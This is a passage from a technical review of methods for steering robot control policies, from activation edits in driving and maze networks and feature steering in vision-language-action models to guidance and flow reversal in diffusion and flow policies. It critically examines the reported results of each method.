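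The paper doesn't show whether frequency matching was needed to find unit 249. A value of −20 is so large that it might have a visible effect in many of the layer's 256 units. The obvious test is to write the same values into randomly chosen units and count how often the car brakes or changes lane. The hypothesis would have strong support if only the matched unit worked, but if one in five random units did, a person could find useful units by trial and error. Neither the paper nor its appendices report such a baseline or compare the best match with the second or third best.

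The student project added a command that brakes and changes lane at once. To brake, the command sets unit 20 to −20 instead of overwriting unit 249. The students give no reason for using a different unit, and it could be a mistake, but they report that the car slowed down and then changed lane. If unit 20 caused the slowing, at least two units can brake the car.

Some matches are also likely to be wrong. When a robot walks, its legs, body and many of its units all move at the rhythm of its steps, so a similar frequency is weak evidence for any particular unit. Units that mainly pass on a sensor reading can also mislead. For example, a unit that carries the car's measured speed would match speed almost perfectly, but holding it high could make the policy brake, because the rest of the network would respond as if the car were going too fast. The phase formula would then give the wrong sign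 even if the measurements had no errors.

Li and colleagues also traced the speed unit and the side-distance unit of the finished PPO policy back through training. The discrepancy between the speed unit and actual speed fell sharply between epochs 20 and 30, just as the success rate rose. The discrepancy for the side-distance unit fell along with the share of drives that ended off the road. From this, they conclude that the primitives emerge as the policy learns. However, they chose these two units because their discrepancy was lowest at the end of training, so almost any unit chosen this way would probably have had a higher discrepancy earlier.

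Li and colleagues tested only continuous control with lists of measurements as input, and left image-based networks and discrete actions to future work. They usually found the strength of each intervention by trial and error. They state that the method offers no theoretical guarantee of safety, and that a conflict between the person and the policy could create new risks.

### Moving the goal in a maze network

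In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) applied the same general idea to a policy that works from images. Other researchers had trained it to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a small colour picture of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put.

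During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the policy sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two places split. Always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese would be right in 71.4% of cases. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right in 82.4%. The choice is therefore partly predictable from the maze. They interpret this as a sign that the policy has two goals whose strength depends on the situation.

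A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, and each cell in a grid corresponds to a region of the picture. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 that tracked its position. In channel 55, for instance, the high values appeared where the cheese was. Because the maze and the channels are both grids, people could find these channels by eye, without frequency matching.

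They then tested whether the 11 channels affect behaviour. They replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely move at the fork changed. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the move changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. So the channels mostly convey the position of the cheese, but they seem to carry some other information.

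Unlike Li and colleagues, Mini and colleagues included a random baseline. They measured the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves over all open squares of 30 mazes. For the 11 tracking channels, the change was 1.26% when the new activations came from mazes with cheese in random places and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, it was 0.54% and 0.60%. The position of the cheese made a difference only in the tracking channels. They acknowledge that the effect is weaker than they would expect if these channels depended only on the cheese's position.

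To steer the agent, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the cell corresponding to the target location. The agent often went there, sometimes passing the real cheese on the way. But it ignored some targets, as the unedited policy ignores some cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top-right corner.

Their measure of success is the normalized path probability. For a target t steps away, it is:

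P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

Each factor is the probability that the policy takes the correct next step on the shortest path, and the root makes short and long paths comparable. On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all 11 channels, with a value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

These numbers are average probabilities per step, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk straight to the target in only about 1.3% of attempts. At 0.695, it would do so in about 2.6%, so a small difference between the averages can double the chance of a direct walk over a longer path. The true rate of arrival should be higher, because the agent could still reach the target after a detour. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either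 edit.

### Several copies of the same goal

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network stores its goal redundantly. Several channels contain the position of the cheese, and later layers combine them. Editing one channel changes only part of those layers' input, which explains why the agent sometimes doesn't respond to the edit and why changing all 11 channels works better. They take the stronger effect of real cheese as a sign of further mechanisms they haven't found.

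Another possible explanation for that last result is that later layers respond less reliably to an edit than to real cheese, even if the edit covers every relevant channel. Real cheese produces a natural pattern in all the channels at once, while an edit puts one unusually high value in a single cell. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

In either case, a person who finds one unit that moves the agent doesn't necessarily control its goal, because redundant copies of the goal may still point somewhere else. For the same reason, switching off one unit may not switch off the goal. Redundancy might also explain why Policy Dissection works as well as it does. If several units can brake a car, the method doesn't have to find the best one.

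A second technique changes all 32,768 activations at once. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They called the difference the cheese vector and added it to the network's activations with a weight α:

z′ = z + α × (z_with cheese − z_without cheese)

With α = −1, the agent became much less likely to head for the cheese at the fork, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were not there. With α = +1, little changed. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. In Policy Dissection, v and −v are expected to have opposite effects, but these results show that this doesn't hold for every network or every kind of edit. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares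 of its original position.

Dedicated goal channels may not appear in every policy. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends the maze study to Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The thesis used a smaller network with five convolutional layers. In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects, rather than separate channels to each, and the strength of the activation indicated which object the agent should pursue next.

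This made a surprisingly crude intervention possible. In a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of runs. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every activation in one late layer, it went for the green key in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%, and adding 0.3 in an earlier layer instead raised that to 75%. Steering vectors like those of Mini and colleagues were much less effective here.

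The thesis explains this by how activations change during a game. Strongly negative values mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Adding a constant makes the activations resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is no longer the target. In another test, setting the activations to zero in some regions kept the agent out of those regions in every trial, although nothing blocked its path. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to do this.

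Zero is a normal value for these units, so that test is fairly good evidence about how the network works. The other edits provide weaker evidence. When the experimenter changed single cells in a channel, most of the edits that redirected the agent needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Such edits can work reliably through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one network. The thesis does not explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key, so anyone using this technique would have to find the right offset for each target by experiment, much as Li and colleagues did with c.

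## Steering the internal features of vision-language-action models

Researchers tried out units one by one in the driving and maze policies, but this is hardly practical in a VLA, since OpenVLA has more than 350,000 units in its feed-forward layers alone. However, a VLA starts as a model that reads and writes text, so researchers can search for many of its units by word.

### Reading a unit as a list of words

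The backbone of a VLA is a transformer, a network that represents each word and each patch of the image as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The update is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = m₁(x) w₁ + m₂(x) w₂ + … + mₙ(x) wₙ

Here x is the incoming vector, mᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i, and wᵢ is the unit's value vector, which stays the same after training. Unit i therefore always pushes along the same line, and only the size and sign of the push depend on the input.

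To produce a word, a language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix, W_out, which gives a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Value vectors have the same length as the final vector, so the same calculation works on each of them separately:

pᵢ = softmax(W_out wᵢ)

The tokens with the highest probabilities suggest what unit i contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find units for steering robots. One unit in π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, has "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer" among its ten most probable tokens.

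Robot training teaches the model to output only actions, so it could have erased such units. Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer and looked for a common pattern in at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. They found patterns about as often after robot training as before. The test is lenient because a person decides what counts as a pattern after seeing the tokens, but they used the same rule before and after training.

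### Setting a cluster to a fixed strength

To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues choose a cluster of units with similar top tokens, such as "fast" or "up", and overwrite their activations:

mᵢ = α if unit i is in the cluster, otherwise mᵢ(x)

The strength α stays the same throughout the run. Policy Dissection also overwrites units on every pass, but it selects them by the rhythm of their activity rather than by words.

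In simulation, the team tested "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 units in OpenVLA, with strengths from 2 to 20. They ran each of ten long LIBERO tasks ten times per setting. The robot's hand moved an average of 27.73% farther with the fast clusters than with the slow ones, and the largest difference was 148.54%. Effect sizes ranged from slightly negative to large, so the slow cluster apparently produced larger movements in at least one comparison.

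These figures compare two steered policies, so they don't show how much either cluster changed the normal speed. Häon and colleagues also report no success rates for this experiment, so a robot that moved fast but dropped objects could still have raised the average.

The choice of layers also affected how far the hand moved. An "up" cluster chosen from the first half of the layers moved it an average of 0.007 in the measured direction, compared with 0.086 for a cluster from the second half and 0.098 for one from all layers.

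Before testing on a physical arm, the team fine-tuned π0-FAST on their own demonstrations. In 75 of them, the arm carried a toy penguin at a low, medium or high height to a basket. In another 120, it carried a toy seal to a plate at different speeds. The prompts paired with these demonstrations never mentioned height or speed.

The researchers then set six units to a strength of 10 for each of "low", "high", "slow" and "fast". For comparison, they ran the policy without steering, with six random units at the same strength, and with extra words in the prompt, such as "low place penguin in basket". They ran each version ten times.

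The "low" cluster produced the lowest paths and the "slow" cluster the smallest movements, while the "high" and "fast" clusters produced movements similar to those of the unsteered policy. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movement as high and fast. The random units had little effect, which is some evidence that the choice of units matters, though the team tried only one random set.

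In the speed test, however, the team computed the actions of every version from the same observations but had the arm execute only the unsteered ones. The result shows that the cluster shortens the predicted movements, but not that the arm could complete the task that way, because each slower movement would change what the cameras see next.

Steering also had a stronger effect than adding words to the instruction. But nothing in the fine-tuning had linked "low" to a height, and "slow safe place seal on blue plate" is an odd instruction. Comparing the two methods on a policy trained on varied instructions would be a harder test of steering.

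### From a fixed strength to a target

Steering at a fixed strength pushes equally hard throughout the task. If a robot has to put a mug in a microwave, an upward push helps while the hand is too low but becomes a problem when the mug has to go under the top of the opening. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the steered arm hits the top of the microwave.

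Speed is even harder to steer because it depends on how the hand's position changes between steps. OpenVLA computes each action from the current image and the instruction, with no record of earlier steps. A unit associated with "fast" can influence the next action, but the network does not measure whether the arm is moving at the desired speed.

Babu and colleagues' method, CTRL-STEER, adds this measurement from outside. Someone sets a target c*, such as a height, and the program compares it with the current value cₜ at every step:

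eₜ = c* − cₜ

αₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

This is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. The proportional term responds to the current error, and the integral term grows if the error persists. The derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting.

Suppose the target is 0.5 m and the hand is at 0.3 m, so the error is 0.2. The previous error was 0.25, and all errors so far add up to 1.0. Babu and colleagues set the three constants to 4, 0.5 and 1, which gives a strength of 4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × (0.2 − 0.25) = 1.25. The program keeps the strength between 0 and 20.

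A PID controller has no information about whether the task is going well, so Babu and colleagues also trained a small network with reinforcement learning to set the strengths. Its inputs are the activations of the selected units, their latest changes, the previous strengths and the elapsed time. Its reward combines height or speed with success at the task. The network starts from the PID controller's output and needs separate training for each task.

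The learned controller has no input for a target, and its reward increases with height or speed, so a person could not set a particular height during a run. The PID controller accepts a target, but the researchers fixed it in advance at twice the hand's initial height or at 30 cm per second.

### How much the controllers actually steer

Babu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on four groups of LIBERO tasks, with ten tasks per group and 20 runs per task. The table averages the results over the four groups.

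| Strength | Average height | Success when steering height | Average speed | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.792 m | 71.37% | 14.24 cm/s | 71.37% |
| Fixed at 5 | 0.791 m | 70.75% | 14.40 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 0.790 m | 71.25% | 14.14 cm/s | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 20 | 0.756 m | 27.37% | 12.31 cm/s | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 0.791 m | 71% | 14.26 cm/s | 72.5% |
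| Learned controller | 0.787 m | 73.88% | 14.21 cm/s | 76.12% |

Strong fixed steering ruins the policy's success rate, but the two controllers do not. Babu and colleagues conclude that their method gives a better trade-off between steering and success. But the controllers hardly changed the height or the speed, and the learned controller slightly lowered the average of each. In the group of long tasks, it lowered the hand by almost 3 cm even though its reward favoured height. The largest increase in height for either controller in any group was 6 mm.

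These averages show almost no steering, so they don't demonstrate a trade-off between steering and success. On this evidence, a person who wanted the arm to move higher would do about as well by leaving the policy alone. A fixed strength of 5 closely matches the PID controller on all four measures, so comparing the controller with a fixed strength of 20 makes feedback look more valuable than it is.

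Babu and colleagues argue that averages can hide the effect of steering, because the hand has to stay low or nearly still while it grasps. They therefore report other measures, but these show little more effect. The 95th percentile of height was 0.905 m without steering, 0.903 m with PID and 0.899 m with the learned controller. The measure for speed above 20 cm per second also barely changed.

Another measure, the area above a threshold height, adds up the hand's height over time, so it can rise simply because a run takes longer. In a test with another policy, X-VLA, the learned controller raised this measure from 162 to 400, although the average and 95th-percentile heights were both slightly lower than without steering.

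Babu and colleagues suggest that where height did not increase, the controller reduced its push to avoid disrupting the task. That may be true in cases like the microwave, but a controller with almost no effect would produce much the same averages as one that reduced its push at the right moments.

The choice of units may be part of the problem. The team selected ten units using the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and the PID controller gives all of them the same strength. If the ten include units for both "up" and "down", a higher strength pushes in both directions at once.

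The learned controller's higher success rate is also weak evidence for steering. Its reward included success on the task it was tested on, so it may only have learned to help the policy succeed. With 800 runs per method, the gain from 71.37% to 73.88% could easily be chance, but the gain to 76.12% is less likely to be.

The method looks better on simulated pick-and-place tasks based on another dataset, BridgeData V2. The learned controller increased average speed from 16.93 to 21.38 and success from 40% to 48.9%. The PID controller also improved both, but by less, reaching a speed of 18.90 and 45.8% success. A fixed strength of 20 was faster, at 25.18, but succeeded in only 14.9% of runs. These results are consistent with both controllers offering a better trade-off between speed and success, but the figures come without error margins, and LIBERO was by far the larger test.

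### Estimating a feature before changing it

Value vectors require a suitable word, and there is no obvious word for gripping a mug by its handle rather than its rim. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) starts from labelled examples instead. The paper defines a feature of the robot's behaviour as observable at a layer if a single function can calculate it from that layer's activations for every input. The feature is controllable to a target range if a single way of editing the activations always brings it into that range. No real policy meets these definitions exactly, so the paper measures how close a policy comes.

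Their observer is linear. With x as the average of all the token vectors at one layer, it estimates the feature as:

ξ̂ = W · x + b

Training chooses W and b so that the estimates match the labels. A controller then makes the smallest change to x that brings the estimate into a range from ξ_min to ξ_max:

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖² if the estimate is too low

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖² if it is too high

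u = 0 if it is already in the range

The program adds u to every token vector at that layer. u points along W because a change perpendicular to W would alter the activations without altering the estimate. If the observer predicts a lift of 0.14 m and the limit is 0.10 m, the controller lowers the estimate by 0.04 m. If the prediction is 0.08 m, the controller does nothing, whereas a method that adds a fixed vector would still change the activations.

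Buurmeijer and colleagues first tested observers on four VLAs. The observers estimated the hand's position well, with R² values between 0.81 and 1.00 (1 is a perfect fit). They were clearly worse at estimating the coming action, especially on recordings from real robots.

They then steered π0.5 while it carried out tasks. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice, in 100 simulated runs for the bottle task and 50 runs on a physical arm for each of the others. "Value vectors" is the team's own use of Häon and colleagues' method.

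| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grip a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These effects are far larger than those CTRL-STEER achieved on LIBERO, and the robot grasped the mug in every run. For the blender and oven, though, the researchers counted only whether the robot handled the chosen object, not whether it finished the task. They also don't claim that the method is safe. Even 50 correct choices out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of around 6%, which is high when an error could mean putting a fork in a blender.

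The controller guarantees only that the observer's estimate falls in the range. If that estimate is wrong, or the rest of the network responds unexpectedly, the robot may still do the wrong thing, as it did in about a quarter of the mug runs.

The observers learned from the 50 unsteered runs of each task, which for the mug would have contained only about seven handle grasps. So the method can make an occasional behaviour common, but it would have no examples to learn from if the policy never gripped the handle. Each new preference also needs its own labels.

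Simple physical limits can be enforced more directly by clipping the policy's commands, which needs no access to the network. Buurmeijer and colleagues compared methods in 100 simulated runs each, requiring the robot to lift an object by less than 0.10 m or by more than 0.20 m. Clipping worked well. Their controller also greatly improved compliance and kept task success high, while changing the prompt had no useful effect. Value vectors met the upper limit about 74% of the time and never met the lower one. Changing activations is easier to justify for choices such as which object to take, which are hard to express as limits on movement.

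### Searching for features without labels

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

For any given input, nearly all the z values are zero. Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and training requires no labels. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, steer a single feature by scaling it:

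h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

Setting α to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. If the feature is inactive, zᵢ is zero, so even a large α has no effect.

The formula changes only one feature because using the autoencoder's full reconstruction can harm the policy. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in OpenVLA's middle layer with their reconstruction, success on LIBERO fell from 68% to zero, although the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance. In π0.5, a similar replacement left success above 95%. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can change the choice, and the mistakes accumulate as the robot moves.

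To find useful features, the researchers looked for ones whose activity changed at key moments in the hand's path, such as a grasp. Removing one such feature from OpenVLA's last layer lowered the success rate by an average of 19.2 percentage points, whereas removing a random active feature had no clear effect. In π0.5, removing any single feature from the vision-language backbone had little effect, but removing a highly ranked feature from the action module often reduced the success rate to almost zero.

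Stopping a robot from working is much easier than making it work differently. When Jin and colleagues varied α between 0 and 1 in the action module, the success rate jumped from near zero to normal over a narrow range. They also found two features that adjusted behaviour more gently. With α at 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in another. It succeeded in all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second.

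One of the two was a feature they had picked at random, though, and they had screened six for each task. The experiment shows that useful features exist, but the ranking did not reliably find them. On a physical arm, they limited the range of α because strong edits could cause large, dangerous movements. Scaling some features changed how closely the arm approached the coloured chips named in the instruction, but did not reliably control which colour it went to.

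A feature's name can also be misleading. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named features by matching them to recorded facts, such as the direction of the next movement, then held one feature at a high value while the simulated robot ran. In OpenVLA, the arm's movement matched the feature's name for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

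In π0.5, steering moved the arm along the intended axis but in the opposite direction. Keeping the feature for +x movement highly active reduced the share of steps with +x movement from 36% to 6%. The feature's label correctly described when it was active, so anyone who only watched the activations would miss the error. Policy Dissection's speed unit carries the same risk, and here the problem appeared in an actual test.

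It is also unclear how many features apply beyond a few familiar scenes. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues had classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. They attribute these low shares partly to the earlier method, which averaged all the tokens of an image before training the autoencoder. When Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate, many of the names they gave to features still fit in new episodes.

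Some quantities may not fit a single direction. The position of a hand has three coordinates, and an ordinary autoencoder may split it into many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares an ordinary autoencoder with one whose features are small blocks of numbers, for example three per block. The magnitude of a block indicates how strongly the feature is present, and the values within it can indicate where the hand is or which kind of object the camera sees.

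In the main steering test, the instruction told the robot to put one object in a basket, and an edit to the noun's activations was meant to redirect it to another object. The robot completed the redirected task in 93.3% of 60 trials with blocks and 75.0% with ordinary features. Each method edited between two and three features on average, but a block contains three numbers, so the block edits were larger. Ordinary features did better in a separate test that edited the image tokens, reproducing 97.3% of the intended shift in the predicted movement, compared with 84.6% for blocks.

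Only the noun edit was tested in a full run, with the robot acting on its own steered output. An edit to the image tokens would have to follow the object as it or the camera moves. The noun edit is good evidence about what the features represent, but a person steering the robot could normally get the same result by naming the other object.

### The missing operator

None of these six papers describes a person adjusting the steering while the robot moves. Researchers chose the units, target or range before each run, and software then steered the policy. Ahmed and colleagues held features at fixed values to check whether they had named them correctly, not to control the robot. The test in which five drivers used Policy Dissection's keys is therefore still better evidence about human use, although the policy was much smaller.

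Buurmeijer and colleagues' method would probably be the easiest to turn into a live control. A slider could set the permitted range, and the calculation adds only about 1% to the time for each policy call. But none of these experiments tested whether a person could tell from the robot's movement when to adjust the slider, or by how much. Timing would also matter because, as Buurmeijer and colleagues point out, a later intervention cannot undo a choice the robot has already carried out. For example, if the gripper has already closed on the rim of a mug, it is too late to use the slider to choose the handle.

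## Biasing the sampling of actions in diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow policies generate actions from noise, and a person can steer them by influencing the unfinished action. This is easier than steering through activations, whose meaning someone must first work out, because the unfinished action is already a list of movements in the same form as a joystick command. A program can therefore bring the person's command into the calculation before the action is final.

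### From noise to an action

At each refinement step, a flow policy's network takes in the current chunk, the observation o and the time t, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action). It outputs a velocity v, which gives the direction and rate of change for every number in the chunk:

a_{t+Δ} = a_t + Δ × v(a_t, t, o)

π0.5 normally takes ten steps, so Δ is 0.1. To train the network, engineers mix a recorded action a₁ with random noise a₀:

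a_t = t a₁ + (1 − t) a₀

The network learns to output a₁ − a₀, the direction from the noise to the action. A diffusion policy works similarly, but its network usually estimates the noise to remove, and some versions add fresh noise at every step.

In the earlier example of passing a jug on either side, one number in the chunk is the hand's sideways movement, from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). A starting value of −0.3 might end up at −0.7, and +0.3 at +0.7. In a flow policy, nothing after the first draw is random, so the starting noise determines which side the arm passes on. A person can influence the action by changing the starting value, pushing the number during the steps, or choosing between several finished actions.

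### Starting from the person's command

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, changed the starting point. Their method, partial diffusion, adds noise to the person's command and lets the policy remove it:

a_γ = (1 − γ) u + γ ε

Here u is the command, ε is random noise, and γ sets the proportion of noise. The policy treats the mixture as a partly refined action and carries out only the remaining steps.

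Suppose the person pushes the joystick to the left, so u = −0.8, and the random draw is ε = 0.4. With γ = 0, the mixture is −0.8 and no steps remain, so the robot executes the command unchanged. With γ = 0.5, the mixture is −0.2, and the policy runs the last five of its ten steps. The robot will probably still move left, but the policy can correct the height of the hand or the angle of the gripper. With γ = 1, the mixture is 0.4, which is pure noise. The policy runs all ten steps, and the command has no effect.

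The method works because noise blurs details. A crude command and a skilled movement in the same direction look alike once both are noisy enough, so the policy removes the noise as if a skilled movement lay underneath. But the noise also blurs the person's intention, and it is hard to find a γ that removes the clumsiness and keeps the intention. *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found partial diffusion very sensitive to γ. Zou and colleagues found that a few denoising steps can change an action a great deal while further steps add little, so a γ of 0.2 may give the policy much more than a fifth of the influence.

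Partial diffusion can also be slow, because every new command requires several passes through the network. *FlashBack* (Sun et al., 2025) addresses this with a consistency model, a network trained to turn noise into a finished sample in very few steps.

### Pulling the sample towards a target

Guidance starts from pure noise, as usual, and adds a push g to every step:

a_{t+Δ} = a_t + Δ × (v(a_t, t, o) + g)

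The program estimates where the finished movement would end, measures the distance to the person's target, and calculates which change to the chunk would reduce that distance most quickly. This direction (the gradient), multiplied by a chosen strength, becomes g. Because the network recalculates v after every push, it can adapt the rest of the movement. For example, if the push moves the hand to the left of the jug, the next velocities can turn the wrist to grasp it from that side.

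Zhou and colleagues describe two methods for biasing the actions that a policy samples. Inference-Time Policy Steering, by Wang and colleagues, biases a diffusion policy's samples towards a position that a person has specified. DynaGuide, by Du and Song, uses a separate network to predict what the scene will look like after an action, and biases the samples towards a desired future scene. This allows targets such as an open drawer, which a position alone doesn't describe.

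On 34 single tasks in the CALVIN kitchen, an unguided diffusion policy succeeded in 45% of episodes. Inference-Time Policy Steering raised this to 66% and DynaGuide to 80%. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which mixes the person's command with the policy's finished action, reached 93%. But an expert corrected the robot throughout the task in that method, so the comparison doesn't show that guidance makes worse use of the same human input.

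### Assistron: guidance with a joystick

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete system around guidance, using π0.5 without retraining. The user says what the robot should do, and speech-recognition software passes the words to the policy as its instruction. The policy then moves the arm by itself only until it is about to grasp or release something, because Song and colleagues observed that VLAs often approach the right object and then fail at the moment of contact.

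To recognise that moment, a small network predicts from the wrist camera image whether the gripper is about to open or close. If so, and if the policy's next actions also include a gripper movement, the system suspends the policy's gripper commands and prompts the user for help through an on-screen message and a joystick vibration. The network classified 81.2% of test images correctly. The user can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

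During an intervention, the system treats the joystick command as an imprecise measurement of the action that the user wants. Bayes' rule then combines it with the policy:

p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) × p(a)

The last term is how likely the policy is to produce action a, and p(u | a) is how likely the user would be to give command u if they wanted that action. Song and colleagues assume that the user's errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ². For a single number in the chunk, the push is then approximately:

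g = ((1 − t) / t) × (u − â₁) / (r² + σ²)

r² = (1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²)

Here â₁ is a quick estimate of the finished action, and r² is the uncertainty in that estimate, which shrinks as the noise disappears. Halfway through the process, t = 0.5, so the first factor is 1 and r² is 0.5. If â₁ is +0.2 and the command is −0.8, the difference is −1. With σ² = 0.1, the push is −1 / 0.6, or about −1.67. With σ² = 2, it is only −0.4. A smaller σ² therefore gives the user more authority.

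An exact calculation would trace how each change to the unfinished chunk affects the finished one, but this takes too long to do at every step, so Song and colleagues leave it out. They also compute the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the previous one, which lets the system respond to the joystick 15 times a second instead of 8.

In a test of the system, 17 novices had seven minutes to rearrange a table to match a picture, which involved opening a drawer and putting four objects into the right containers.

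| Method | Subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with spoken instructions | 13.7% | time limit reached |
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |

Assistron was far better than the policy alone but slightly worse than the joystick alone on both measures. However, participants gave joystick or voice input for only 56.5% of the time, and rated the work as significantly less demanding than with the joystick alone, both mentally and physically. Song and colleagues say this halves the active control time, but 56.5% of 324.5 seconds is 183 seconds, a reduction of about 40%. Participants rated Assistron as quicker than the joystick, although it took longer, and trusted it less.

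Song and colleagues report that people who were slower with the joystick saved more time with Assistron (a correlation of 0.76), and conclude that less skilled users benefit more. This correlation is weak evidence because the time saved is the joystick time minus the Assistron time. Anyone who happened to have a bad joystick trial would appear to save a lot of time, even if skill made no difference.

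The table also doesn't show how much the guidance itself contributed, since Assistron differs from the joystick in several ways. A smaller test with one task, putting a grape in a drawer, is more informative. Guidance produced significantly shorter arm paths than either the joystick alone or a weighted average of the user's command and the policy's finished action. It was also significantly faster than the joystick. Averaging can fail when the policy could produce several different movements, because each new sample may oppose the user's command in a different direction.

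In the same task, Song and colleagues found that partial diffusion made π0.5 move erratically. π0.5 refines 32 numbers for each moment of the chunk, but this robot uses only eight of them, and a joystick command supplies only those eight. They filled the other 24 with pure noise, which doesn't match the network's usual input halfway through the process. Guidance avoids the problem because it starts with all 32 numbers as noise. It reduced jerk, a measure of sudden changes in acceleration, from 301 to 45 rad/s³.

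But partial diffusion may not cause all the jerkiness. According to Tang and colleagues, the unused numbers are fixed at −1 in training for this robot. Mixing that value with noise in the same proportion as the command might remove much of the jerkiness.

### Running the flow backward

Instead of adding random noise to a command, Tang and colleagues calculate the noise that belongs to it. For a given observation, a flow policy turns each starting noise into exactly one action, so a program can begin with the command and run the steps in reverse:

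a_{t−Δ} = a_t − Δ × v(a_t, t, o)

When t reaches 0, the program has a noise vector that corresponds to the command. It then runs the policy forward from this noise as usual. This method is called Flow Reversal Steering.

The forward run would return the original command if the steps were infinitely small, but with ten steps the backward and forward runs evaluate the velocity at slightly different points, so they don't cancel exactly. The final action stays close to the command but shifts towards actions more likely under the policy. For example, when the gripper is empty and above the table, a command to move straight ahead becomes a movement ahead and down towards an object.

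The steering therefore comes from a numerical error. Tang and colleagues examined this error in a toy problem with four clusters of likely actions and 1,000 crude commands in the empty space between them. Using fewer steps moved the commands farther and made them more likely. The researchers suspect that the error generally pushes commands towards more probable actions, but they don't prove it.

On a real robot, the person steers with a keyboard. Six keys move the hand along three axes, one controls the gripper and one leaves the next chunk to the policy. No key rotates the hand. Each key press produces a straight movement, which the program refines through the policy, and the arm carries out ten actions before the next key press. An episode of 400 actions needs at most 40 key presses. An operator tried six tasks that were difficult for the policy, 20 times each, and succeeded at least ten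 times at each.

For the large simulated tests, a vision-language model gave the directions instead of a person. On each of 42 LIBERO tasks, π0.5 alone had succeeded at most once in 50 attempts. Flow Reversal Steering raised the success rate by at least ten percentage points on 11 of these tasks. Partial diffusion did so on four, and choosing the best of 16 samples on three. Executing the vision-language model's straight movements without the policy's refinement lowered success overall, so the refinement helped.

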